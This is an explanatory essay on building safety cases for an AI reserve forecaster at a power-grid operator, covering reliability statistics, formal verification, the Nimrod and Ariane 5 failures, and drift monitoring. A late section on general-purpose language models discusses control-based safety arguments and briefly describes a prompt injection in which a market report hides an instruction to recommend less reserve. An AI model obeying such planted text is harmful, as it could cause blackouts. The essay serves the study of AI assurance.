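Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in a fraction p of trials, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without such an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the operator needs enough trials that a model as bad as p would pass them all only 5% of the time:

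- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

This is the calculation behind the 29 exercises for the supervisors. The same rule gives very different results for different targets.

| Claim | Trials without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 350 stressed intervals | 1,050 | 3 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 3,500 stressed intervals | 10,500 | 30 years |
| Fewer than 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

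An operator could just about manage a three-year trial in which the model makes forecasts that nobody acts on. If the supervisors catch nothing and the operator has no better monitor, the limit becomes 1 in 3,500, and a trial would take longer than the model is likely to stay in use.

Even testing many copies at once would take too long to verify the aviation target. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

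The target of one failure per billion hours is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But it is difficult to show that a system meets the target before it flies. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system known only to have run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000.

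Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as testers removed six bugs. They estimated that reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines, but retraining a learned component can change its forecast for every evening, so the count of failure-free trials has to start again.

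A model also has to be much better than its limit to have a good chance of passing. One that makes errors in 1 of 350 stressed intervals meets the target but would pass the three-year trial only 5% of the time. For an even chance of passing, a model's true error rate must be about 1 in 1,500. Allowing one failure raises the number of stressed intervals needed from 1,050 to about 1,660, which takes nearly five years. The operator should decide whether to allow a failure before the trial starts. If it instead extended the trial after each failure until the results looked good, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

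As an exception, Butler and Finelli say that engineers can demonstrate very high reliability in a system that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. They considered this of little use for flight controls, which receive at least ten inputs a second, but the forecaster receives only one every 15 minutes. If a computer needs a tenth of a second for each forecast, it can replay a year's 35,040 intervals in under an hour. But the operator has too few stressed evenings whose outcome it knows and that the supplier did not use for training.

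### Ten intervals, one evening

The 3 ÷ p rule requires independent trials, and neighbouring intervals are not independent. If the model is wrong about a cold front at 17:00, it will probably still be wrong at 17:15, because the weather, the wind farms and the traders will be nearly the same.

Suppose the 350 stressed intervals a year come from 35 evenings with ten intervals each. In the extreme case, the model gets all ten intervals of an evening right or all ten wrong. Three years then provide 105 independent trials instead of 1,050, and a perfect record supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 35. Showing that it is below 1 in 350 would take 30 years.

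The operator can recover some of this by using evenings as the unit throughout. If errors cluster this tightly, ten dangerous forecasts in one evening lead to at most one blackout. The target of about one dangerous event a year then becomes 1 dangerous evening in 35, and three years are enough again. But the operator also has to express the other barriers' miss rates per evening. A supervisor who overlooks a problem at 17:00 may have nine more chances to notice it, or may already have decided that everything is fine.

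Evenings aren't fully independent either, because those in the same cold spell resemble one another. Three mild winters might not include a single severe spell, and a failure-free record would then support a claim only about mild winters. Littlewood and Strigini argue more generally that test cases have to be statistically representative of actual use, because a program's reliability depends on the environment it works in.

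This also helps to explain why the nuclear regulators say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Statistical testing can do this when the trials are independent and representative, but those conditions are hard to meet for the rare situations regulators care about most. Similarly, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

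### Simulation and stress tests

Weather records go back much further than the records of today's grid. The operator could combine 40 years of past weather with a simulation of the current wind farms, power plants and traders, which would give it 40 × 35 = 1,400 stressed evenings. If the model made no dangerous errors on any of them, and the evenings were independent, this would support a dangerous-error rate of at most about 1 in 470 evenings.

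The simulator's accuracy limits how strong that claim can be. Suppose the engineers think that 1 in 200 real evenings involves something the simulator leaves out, such as an unusually strong reaction from traders. The model might fail on all of those evenings, so even a million successful simulated evenings can't support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 200. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that confidence had come to depend on other things, including the trustworthiness of the test set-up and the oracle (the procedure that decides whether each output is right).

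The forecaster shows why the oracle can be a problem. For a past evening, the operator knows how large the imbalance was but can't look up how large it would have been if traders had seen the new model's forecast.

Stress testing means giving the model difficult conditions, such as a sudden drop in wind during the coldest hour on record. It finds failures efficiently, but it is less clear what a success proves. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its expected traffic learns that it can safely carry normal traffic, because more weight is always harder on a bridge. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no comparable scale of stress, and that stress testing is therefore mainly a debugging aid. A forecasting model that works at −20 °C may still fail at −5 °C if the wind changes direction at the wrong moment.

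The operator can use stress tests to put a limit on the overall failure rate if it knows how common the difficult conditions are. Suppose the model makes no dangerous errors in 300 independent simulated evenings of severe cold. The operator can then be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 100 such evenings. If severe cold accounts for 1 in 20 stressed evenings, failures in severe cold add at most 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000 to the overall failure rate. The operator still needs similar evidence for the other 19 in 20, and has to assume that the climate records still give the right proportions.

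### Proving how a network behaves

Tests check individual inputs, whereas formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region. Engineers can apply formal verification to neural networks because a network is a long mathematical formula.

A common kind of neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a toy network has one input, x, between −1 and 1 inclusive. One neuron computes a = max(0, x), another computes b = max(0, −x), and the network outputs a + b. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

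The quick method is to find the range of each neuron separately. Both a and b can be as high as 1, so the output can't exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it doesn't account for a and b never both being positive. The engineer therefore looks at two cases. If x is positive, b is zero and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative or zero, a is zero and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running any tests.

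A neural network can have too many cases to check one by one. Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by combining quick estimates with a search that splits cases only where the estimates are too loose. They can still run out of time on a difficult network.

The best-known aviation example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that no turn is needed. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft.

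In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a verification program called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property was that the network never reports that no turn is needed when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on. The program also found inputs that violated some of the other properties, which engineers can use to fix the network.

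Proving properties of each network separately does not prove that the drone avoids collisions, because that depends on a sequence of advice, with the aircraft moving in between. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. Even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that followed advice instantly and an intruder that flew in a straight line, they found situations in which the system let the aircraft collide. For the grid operator, this is a reason to verify the forecast together with dispatch and the reserve plants wherever it can.

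A proof can also fail to hold once the network runs on its target hardware. Verification programs often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round the results. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard at MIT showed that these rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verifier reported as proved. Engineers can prevent this by including the rounding in the proof, though this takes more computation.

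How much engineers can prove in 2026 depends on the size of the network and the range of inputs the proof must cover. For networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, verification programs can prove or disprove many rules over broad ranges of inputs, often within seconds or minutes. For large image classifiers, the properties that can realistically be proved are much narrower. The field's annual competition has included a classifier with about 138 million weights, but the task was to prove that tiny changes to one particular image would not change the answer. Faster programs will raise these limits, but engineers will still have to state the property exactly. Nobody can define a runway in terms of pixels, so engineers can't yet ask for a proof that a camera system never misses one.

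A forecaster with 20 inputs and a few hundred neurons is a good candidate for formal verification. The operator could try to prove that the forecast shortfall never shrinks when metered wind output falls and nothing else changes, and that the model never forecasts a surplus on a winter evening with almost no wind. Both properties bear directly on the hazard of too little reserve, and testing might take years to find a fault that violates either one.

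No proof about the network can show that it makes dangerous under-forecasts in fewer than 1 of 350 stressed intervals, because the real shortfall depends on weather, machines and traders outside the network. As Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that description may not match reality.

### Adding the evidence together

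Evidence from development, tests and proofs can be stronger in combination, and Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to calculate how much stronger. If a supplier's method has succeeded all n times it was used, and the operator knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). If a supplier's last eight forecasters all met their limits, the chance that the new one will too is therefore 9/10, or 90%, before the operator has tested it. This assumes that the new grid is similar to the previous eight, which the operator should check.

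Suppose the model is either good, making a dangerous forecast on 1 stressed evening in 35, or bad, making one on 1 in 10. The operator runs it for one winter with 35 stressed evenings and sees no dangerous forecasts.

- A good model would manage this with probability (34/35)³⁵ ≈ 0.36.
- A bad one would manage it with probability (9/10)³⁵ ≈ 0.025.
- The chance that the model is good is now (0.9 × 0.36) ÷ (0.9 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.025) ≈ 0.99.

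One winter has raised the operator's confidence from 90% to 99%, whereas the 3 ÷ p rule requires three years. The operator reached 99% sooner partly because of the supplier's record and partly because of the assumption that a model is either good or clearly bad. A model with 1 dangerous evening in 25 would be much harder to tell from a good one.

At the reliability levels aviation requires, combining evidence helps far less. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, engineers who want to be confident of a million hours between failures after only 1,000 hours of testing essentially have to believe it before they start. The grid operator's target is modest enough for testing to change the operator's confidence, provided that the winter was a fair sample. If the model fails only in severe cold and the winter was mild, good and bad models would have done equally well, and the operator should still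 be only 90% confident.

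## Writing and challenging the safety case

The operator now has a hazard analysis, a risk target, three protections, exercise results and test records. Someone still has to explain why these are enough to let the forecaster set reserves. Engineers write that explanation as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

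### From the top claim to the evidence

A safety case starts with a top claim. In an example from *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), the claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The writer has to give the claim's context by specifying which pump it covers, what counts as routine use, and what "adequately" means, in this case that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The writer then argues that the pump is safe if each of its hazards is under control, and splits the top claim into one smaller claim for each hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The writer keeps splitting claims until evidence can support each one directly.

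Hawkins traces this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s divided arguments into a claim, the data behind it and a warrant, which is the reason for thinking that the data support the claim. A file of test results contains only data, with no reason for thinking that, say, 99% accuracy is enough to keep the grid safe. A checklist records that the supplier completed certain steps, but whoever wrote it decided that those steps were enough without knowing anything about this grid. In a safety case, the operator has to argue that the evidence is enough for its own grid, and others can challenge that argument.

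Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for reasoning and circles for evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. The company that runs a nuclear site writes the case and uses it to set the site's operating limits. Inspectors then examine the case. For the UK HPR1000, a reactor of Chinese design, an inspector from the Office for Nuclear Regulation reviewed the claims, arguments and evidence about internal hazards, such as fires inside the plant. The inspector had to judge whether the design could operate safely in Britain, subject to a separate assessment of each site.

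Inspectors also number the issues they find and track each one until they can close it. An Office for Nuclear Regulation inspector closed one issue on the AP1000, an American reactor design, although a few areas of the plant might still need fire detection and suppression. The inspector closed it because the design left room for the plant's operator to add them later. Readers of the file can see what work may remain and who would have to do it.

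### A short case for the forecaster

A full case would have a branch for each of the operator's three hazards. The extract below covers only H-1, too little reserve for the coming shortfall. Its numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.

- **Claim 1 (top claim):** With the forecaster in use, H-1 leads to uncontrolled load shedding no more than once in 100 years.
  - **Setting:** Today's wind farms, power plants and market rules; one fixed version of the model; temperatures from −15 to 35 °C; a supervisor on every shift.
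  - **Reasoning:** Add up the losses from every cause of H-1. The total must be at most 0.01 a year.
  - **Claim 1.1:** Frozen weather feeds cause at most 0.005 losses a year.
    - **Reasoning:** 0.5 dangerous freezes a year × 1/20 missed by the check × 2/5 too big for the reserve floor × 1/2 missed by supervisors = 0.005.
    - **Evidence:** Ten years of feed logs with five dangerous freezes; tests of the check; simulator exercises.
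    - **Doubt:** Five events are few. The true rate could be twice as high.
  - **Claim 1.2:** Market reactions cause at most 0.005 losses a year.
    - **Reasoning:** 0.1 dangerous reactions a year × 1/10 too big for the floor × 1/2 missed by supervisors = 0.005.
    - **Evidence:** A former trader's estimate; tests on a simulated market.
    - **Doubt:** Nobody has yet seen traders react to this model. The exercises used frozen feeds, so supervisors may do worse here.
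  - **Claim 1.3 (weakest link):** All other causes together add nothing.
    - **Evidence:** The hazard analysis; a three-winter trial in which the model, with a working feed, made no dangerous forecast on 105 stressed evenings.
    - **Doubt:** Severe cold could disable the reserve plants, and a trial of forecasts cannot test for that. **Open.**

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 use up the whole target, so claim 1.3 allows no losses from any other cause. The trial falls far short of supporting that. A clean record over 105 evenings is still consistent with 1 dangerous evening in 35, or about one a year. The plausibility check tests for bad data, so it would miss an error that the model makes with good data. If the floor and the supervisors are as effective against these errors as they are against frozen feeds, the errors could cause 1 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.2 losses a year, which is 20 times the target. The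 operator could easily overlook this when studying one cause at a time.

One remedy is to raise the floor on winter evenings from 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Suppose only 1 in 100 dangerous shortfalls is too big for the new floor:

- Model's own errors: 1 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.005
- Frozen feeds: 0.5 × 1/20 × 1/100 × 1/2 ≈ 0.0001
- Market reactions: 0.1 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.0005
- Total ≈ 0.0056 losses a year, or one every 180 years or so

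That leaves some of the target for causes such as severe cold or a summer heatwave, when the floor does not apply. The operator would still have to test its reserve plants in the cold before making the top claim. The extra reserve could cost up to 500 × 4 × 150 × £20 = £6 million a year. The forecaster would also have little influence on winter evenings and would save money mainly when its mistakes matter least. That seems about right for a component with three winters of evidence.

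### The York method for learned components

Claim 1.3 now depends on a narrower claim, that the model is dangerously wrong on no more than 1 stressed evening in 35. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for arguing claims of this kind, developed by researchers at the University of York. The method has six stages that run alongside development, each with a template argument that the developer fills in.

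| Stage | What the developer argues | For the forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The model's role and surroundings are clear | It advises dispatch, behind a check and a floor |
| 2. Requirements | The model's requirements follow from the system's | At most 1 dangerous evening in 35 |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | There are enough cold, windless evenings |
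| 4. Learning | The type of model and the training suit the requirements | Training penalises under-forecasts more heavily |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests show that the model meets them | It passes on evenings it has not seen |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them inside the real system | The control room fills data gaps as the training software did |

The middle stages of AMLAS resemble EASA's learning assurance. The main difference is that AMLAS starts from the hazards of one particular system and ends with an argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows why the starting point matters, using the example of a model that detects road signs for a self-driving car. The model could pass a test that only counts correctly read signs and still put a sign in the wrong place, so that the car stops on a motorway because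 of a sign meant for vehicles taking the exit.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) shows how the AMLAS argument joins the system's safety case. The AMLAS argument's top claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment. This claim carries an explicit assumption that the system's safety process has identified those requirements. In the grid example, the supplier's AMLAS argument would sit under claim 1.3, and the assumption would refer to the operator's hazard analysis. If the operator had never thought of the traders, the safety case would omit the market reaction even if the supplier completed all six AMLAS stages perfectly.

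York also has system-level guidance called SACE. It has eight stages and sits above AMLAS, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct, in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression.

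The Nimrod's safety case, finished eighteen months earlier, concluded that the aircraft was safe. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The review's summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the work but left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air duct, number H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was open. The Ministry of Defence's project team then dealt with the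 remaining hazards and classed H73 as "tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion there as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

The hazard analysis already listed the fatal hazard, H73, so a longer one would not necessarily have saved the aircraft. Someone needed to ask why H73 was still open and what evidence supported rating it improbable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, could have asked, but it signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports and sent someone with an inadequate briefing to the critical handover meeting. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully.

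Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod took no part in its safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. The safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The review found a widespread assumption behind all this that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But British Aerospace had changed the aircraft in that time, adding equipment fed by hot air in about 1979 and permanent mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Both additions contributed to the fire. The air force had also been using its Nimrods more heavily since the late 1990s.

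In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general. He said they were too long, partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He also said that audits checked the process but not the substance. He still called safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them, if they were short and written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. According to Defence Equipment and Support, the review also led to the creation of an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

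### Confirmation bias and its remedies

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to overlook the rest. Leveson argues that safety cases encourage it because their writers set out to show that the system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. A contributor to the *NYTimes* thread on the System Safety mailing list adds that reviewers have the same bias as writers, and prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents.

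Prescriptive rules work best for dangers that engineers have met before. A rule against fuel lines next to hot ducts, for example, would have been hard to argue away in the Nimrod's safety case. Learned components in control rooms have little accident history, so for them it makes more sense to keep the safety case and make it harder for the people writing it to fool themselves.

One way to challenge a safety case is to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. Hawkins wants writers to do this after every layer of claims, while they can still change the design. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, as a record of a dangerous forecast during the trial would be in the grid example. Other defeaters weaken the link between a claim and its evidence, as three mild trial winters would for claim 1.3.

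Writers can respond to a doubt by showing that it is mistaken, by changing the system or the argument, or by adding evidence that a document or test is trustworthy. Some doubts concern how people will use the system, so the operator has to answer them with training and audits. Others require monitoring because nobody can settle them before the system is in use.

In the insulin pump example, experience with earlier pumps showed that some patients were allergic to the materials. This hazard was missing from the list, so a new claim was added to the safety case. Another doubt was that users might modify the pump. The developers replied that they saw no credible way to do this, and cited tests showing that the pump was tamper-proof. The tests make this a reasonable answer rather than another version of "safe anyway". Hawkins recommends recording the doubts that the writers have dismissed, so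 that readers can judge the answers.

This method's weakness is that the writers decide which doubts are significant. Independent assessors can help, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and was still flawed. An assessor needs the time and expertise to read the evidence, and a contract that doesn't penalize them for an unwelcome verdict. It may also help to have the assessor argue the opposite case as convincingly as possible, which for the grid would be that the forecaster will cause a blackout.

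Researchers disagree about a similar idea for advanced AI, in which developers write a safety case, a separate team writes a "risk case" and a regulator reads both. McDermid and colleagues think it might have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. The two groups seem to mean different things by "risk case". The ministry rejected the Nimrod review's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. That decision has little bearing on whether a second team should argue that a system is unsafe.

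The third remedy is to state how confident the writers are, and why. Hawkins keeps these reasons in separate confidence arguments, so that readers can follow the main argument about hazards without also reading about staff qualifications. For claim 1.1, a confidence argument would explain who kept the feed logs and whether they would have noticed every freeze. If a case depends on six claims and its writers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all six are true is only about 74% (0.95⁶), assuming that the doubts are independent.

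### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Offshore oil is the usual example in debates about safety cases, and both sides cite it. Britain required safety cases for offshore installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that the North Sea's recurring major accidents have since ceased. Leveson has written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, calls this a "bold statement".

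Both could be right, because Zotov compares one industry before and after a change, while Leveson compares different industries. Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. Operators and regulators made many other changes after Piper Alpha, and offshore drilling would be more dangerous than most work whatever the rules were.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", even though all three work at York, where much of the method comes from. They found a literature review, interviews with practitioners and accounts of individual projects, but hardly any systematic tests. Good tests would be hard to run because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues also point out that safety cases are very likely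 to have some effect, since they use money that could go to other safety work.

The Nimrod review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That judgement concerns only one accident, but it is detailed, since the existing safety case had already listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The accident also shows that a bad safety case can be worse than none, because this one falsely reassured the ministry. For the grid operator, the best argument for writing a safety case is more modest: setting out claim 1.3 exposed a gap that separate calculations had missed.

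### A general-purpose model in the control room

Suppose the operator replaces its forecaster with a general-purpose language model from an AI developer. The model reads weather bulletins, outage notices and market reports, and recommends how much reserve to request. The developer knows nothing about the grid, and the operator doesn't know how the model was trained.

| Claim | Who can argue it | Evidence |
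|---|---|---|
| The model resists attempts to manipulate it | Developer | Attacks by expert testers |
| The model will not change without notice | Developer | Contract terms and release records |
| It rarely recommends too little reserve on this grid | Operator, if the developer keeps the version fixed | A trial in the control room |
| A bad recommendation rarely causes a blackout | Operator | The floor and the supervisors' exercises |
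| The model and an AI that checks it will not fail together | Neither alone | Training data from both models' developers, and the operator's own fault tests |

Dobbe holds that safety goals make sense only for a whole system in its setting, which would make it meaningless to claim that a general-purpose model is safe in isolation. McDermid and colleagues give examples that support this. The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home and in a factory. One of these researchers also advised on an electric motor whose safety was meant to be analysed without reference to any particular car. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle. Covering every arrangement proved more complex than analysing an actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

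Dobbe's view is right about claims that a model is safe, but less so about claims that it lacks a dangerous ability. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, that is as true in a control room as anywhere else, as long as nobody retrains it or gives it new tools. Claims like this are where AI developers and researchers began. Clymer and colleagues proposed an influential framework in 2024 with four kinds of argument, which McDermid and colleagues summarise. It is revealing to try each one on the grid:

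- **Inability:** The model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Any model that recommends reserve can recommend too little, so this argument fails immediately.
- **Control:** Other measures prevent the outcome. On the grid, these are the operator's floor and supervisors, which the developer cannot vouch for.
- **Trustworthiness:** The model could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended. Someone would have to show this on the grid's own stressed evenings.
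- **Deference:** A credible AI adviser judges the model safe. McDermid and colleagues warn that the two may fail in the same way unless the adviser is a different model with different training data.

The UK's AI Security Institute has since built on this framework. Its researchers published a template for arguing that a model cannot give dangerous help with cyberattacks, and a sketch of a safety case based on control measures. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Much of this work is meant to prevent catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The blackout in the grid example would do £100 million of harm, which is below that threshold, so a developer could complete such a safety case without considering the operator's loss.

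Two papers from 2026 criticize existing approaches for nearly opposite reasons. Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Established safety cases begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Those for frontier models mostly begin after training and focus on whether tests have found anything bad enough to prevent release. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They also object to a published example that cites evidence for the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two.

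This criticism is fair, but the remedy is harder to apply than it sounds. Aircraft engineers can explain how a wing's shape prevents a stall, but AI developers usually can't explain how a training decision prevents a particular behaviour, so they have to rely more on tests. The alternative example that Feakins and colleagues offer also wrongly treats a model's ability to help with chemical or nuclear weapons as a "hazardous event", although an ability is not an event. McDermid and colleagues, who include one of the same authors, had written a year earlier that such capabilities are not hazards.

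*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the established method has to change. That method assumes a stable system with a specification, whereas developers train a general-purpose model and then discover what it can do, and they may update it without giving its users a say. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for these problems. One is for arguing that a new system is no riskier than what it replaces, in cases where nobody can say what the right answer would have been.

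The grid operator could use that template by running the language model beside the old forecaster on the same evenings. But the comparison would miss dangers that only the new model has. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a market report telling the model to recommend less reserve. The old forecaster takes only numbers as input, so its record can't be used to estimate how often this might happen.

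The operator will also find it harder to get good evidence about the language model than about the forecaster. A three-winter trial needs the same version throughout, and the developer may retire that version sooner. Replaying old evenings is quicker, but the model may have learned about those evenings from news and weather reports in its training data. Without any such evidence, the operator has to assume that the model could be wrong on all 35 stressed evenings a year. Even with the higher floor, that would mean 35 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.175 losses a year, more than 17 times the target. The operator would then have to set its reserves by other means on stressed evenings and use the language model only when the grid has slack.

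## Keeping the case valid after deployment

The operator's safety case applies to today's wind farms, power plants and market rules, and to one version of the model. All of these will change while the forecaster is in use, and the safety argument can become false even if no component fails. The European space programme lost its first Ariane 5 rocket in a similar way in 1996, after engineers reused a guidance unit that had worked well on Ariane 4.

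### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then broke up. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit and its software were practically the same as on Ariane 4.

One of the unit's programs aligned it before launch and did nothing useful after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had let this program run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, as it did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but engineers kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked.

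The program calculated a value that rose with the rocket's horizontal speed, then converted it into a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. The value could not get that high on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

1. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error.
2. The active unit ran the same software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later.
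3. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read them as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air forces tore the rocket apart.

Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these three either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked that reasoning against the new rocket. Full flight simulations could also have revealed the problem, but in 1992 the project decided to use software stand-ins for the real units, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified.

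Much of this also applies to learned components. The unit's clean record was evidence only about flights on Ariane 4, just as the forecaster's three-winter trial is evidence only about the grid during those winters. The board also wanted suppliers to declare the limits of every critical device, and an operational design domain serves that purpose for a learned component.

A learned component is harder to check than the Ariane software because a reviewer cannot read its limits in the code. The Ariane software also detected its own error, which a neural network usually does not do when its inputs are unlike its training data. The change of rocket happened on a known date, which gave engineers an obvious time to review everything, but a grid changes a little every week. The grid operator does have the advantage of getting a new result every 15 minutes and having other protections in place, whereas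 Ariane 5 had to work on its first flight.

### Measuring the assumptions

The operator can make each assumption in the safety case measurable and choose an alarm level and a response for it in advance. The alarm levels below are invented.

| Assumption | Measurement | Alarm level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weather feed freezes dangerously 0.5 times a year | Feed logs | 2 freezes in a year | Repair the feed and recalculate the risk |
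| The model is dangerously wrong on at most 1 stressed evening in 35 | Largest under-forecast each evening | 3 dangerous evenings in a winter | Use the fallback forecast on stressed evenings |
| Few shortfalls exceed the 1,000-megawatt floor | Largest shortfall each evening | Any above 900 megawatts | Review the floor |
| Supervisors miss half of the bad forecasts | Simulator exercises | 14 misses in 20 | Improve the screens and training, or add protection |
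| Temperatures stay between −15 and 35 °C | Weather forecast | −13 °C expected | Prepare to switch to the fallback |

Where possible, the alarm should go off before the assumption fails. An alarm at −13 °C goes off while the model is still inside its domain, so staff have time to call in extra reserve.

Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. The operator could let any shift supervisor switch to the fallback forecast without asking a manager, and require a safety engineer's agreement to switch back. The manager responsible for the cost of reserve should not make this decision alone, because the accounts show what the extra reserve costs but not any blackout it prevents. If the fallback requires an extra 500 megawatts at £20 per megawatt-hour, it costs £10,000 an hour.

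The operator could test the fallback by having each of its five teams run one eight-hour shift a year without the model, at a cost of 5 × 8 × £10,000 = £400,000. This would show whether the reserve plants can still deliver what the fallback requires and whether staff remember how to work with it. The best time to begin is in mild weather, when the grid has spare capacity.

### Detecting drift

Drift means that conditions have moved away from those in the training data. According to NEI Magazine, a Southwest Research Institute study that informed the NRC found potential gaps concerning AI in 71 of the agency's guides, and the largest group concerned periodic testing, monitoring and reporting. The study recommends that AI systems actively identify inputs very different from those used in development, and anomalous outputs.

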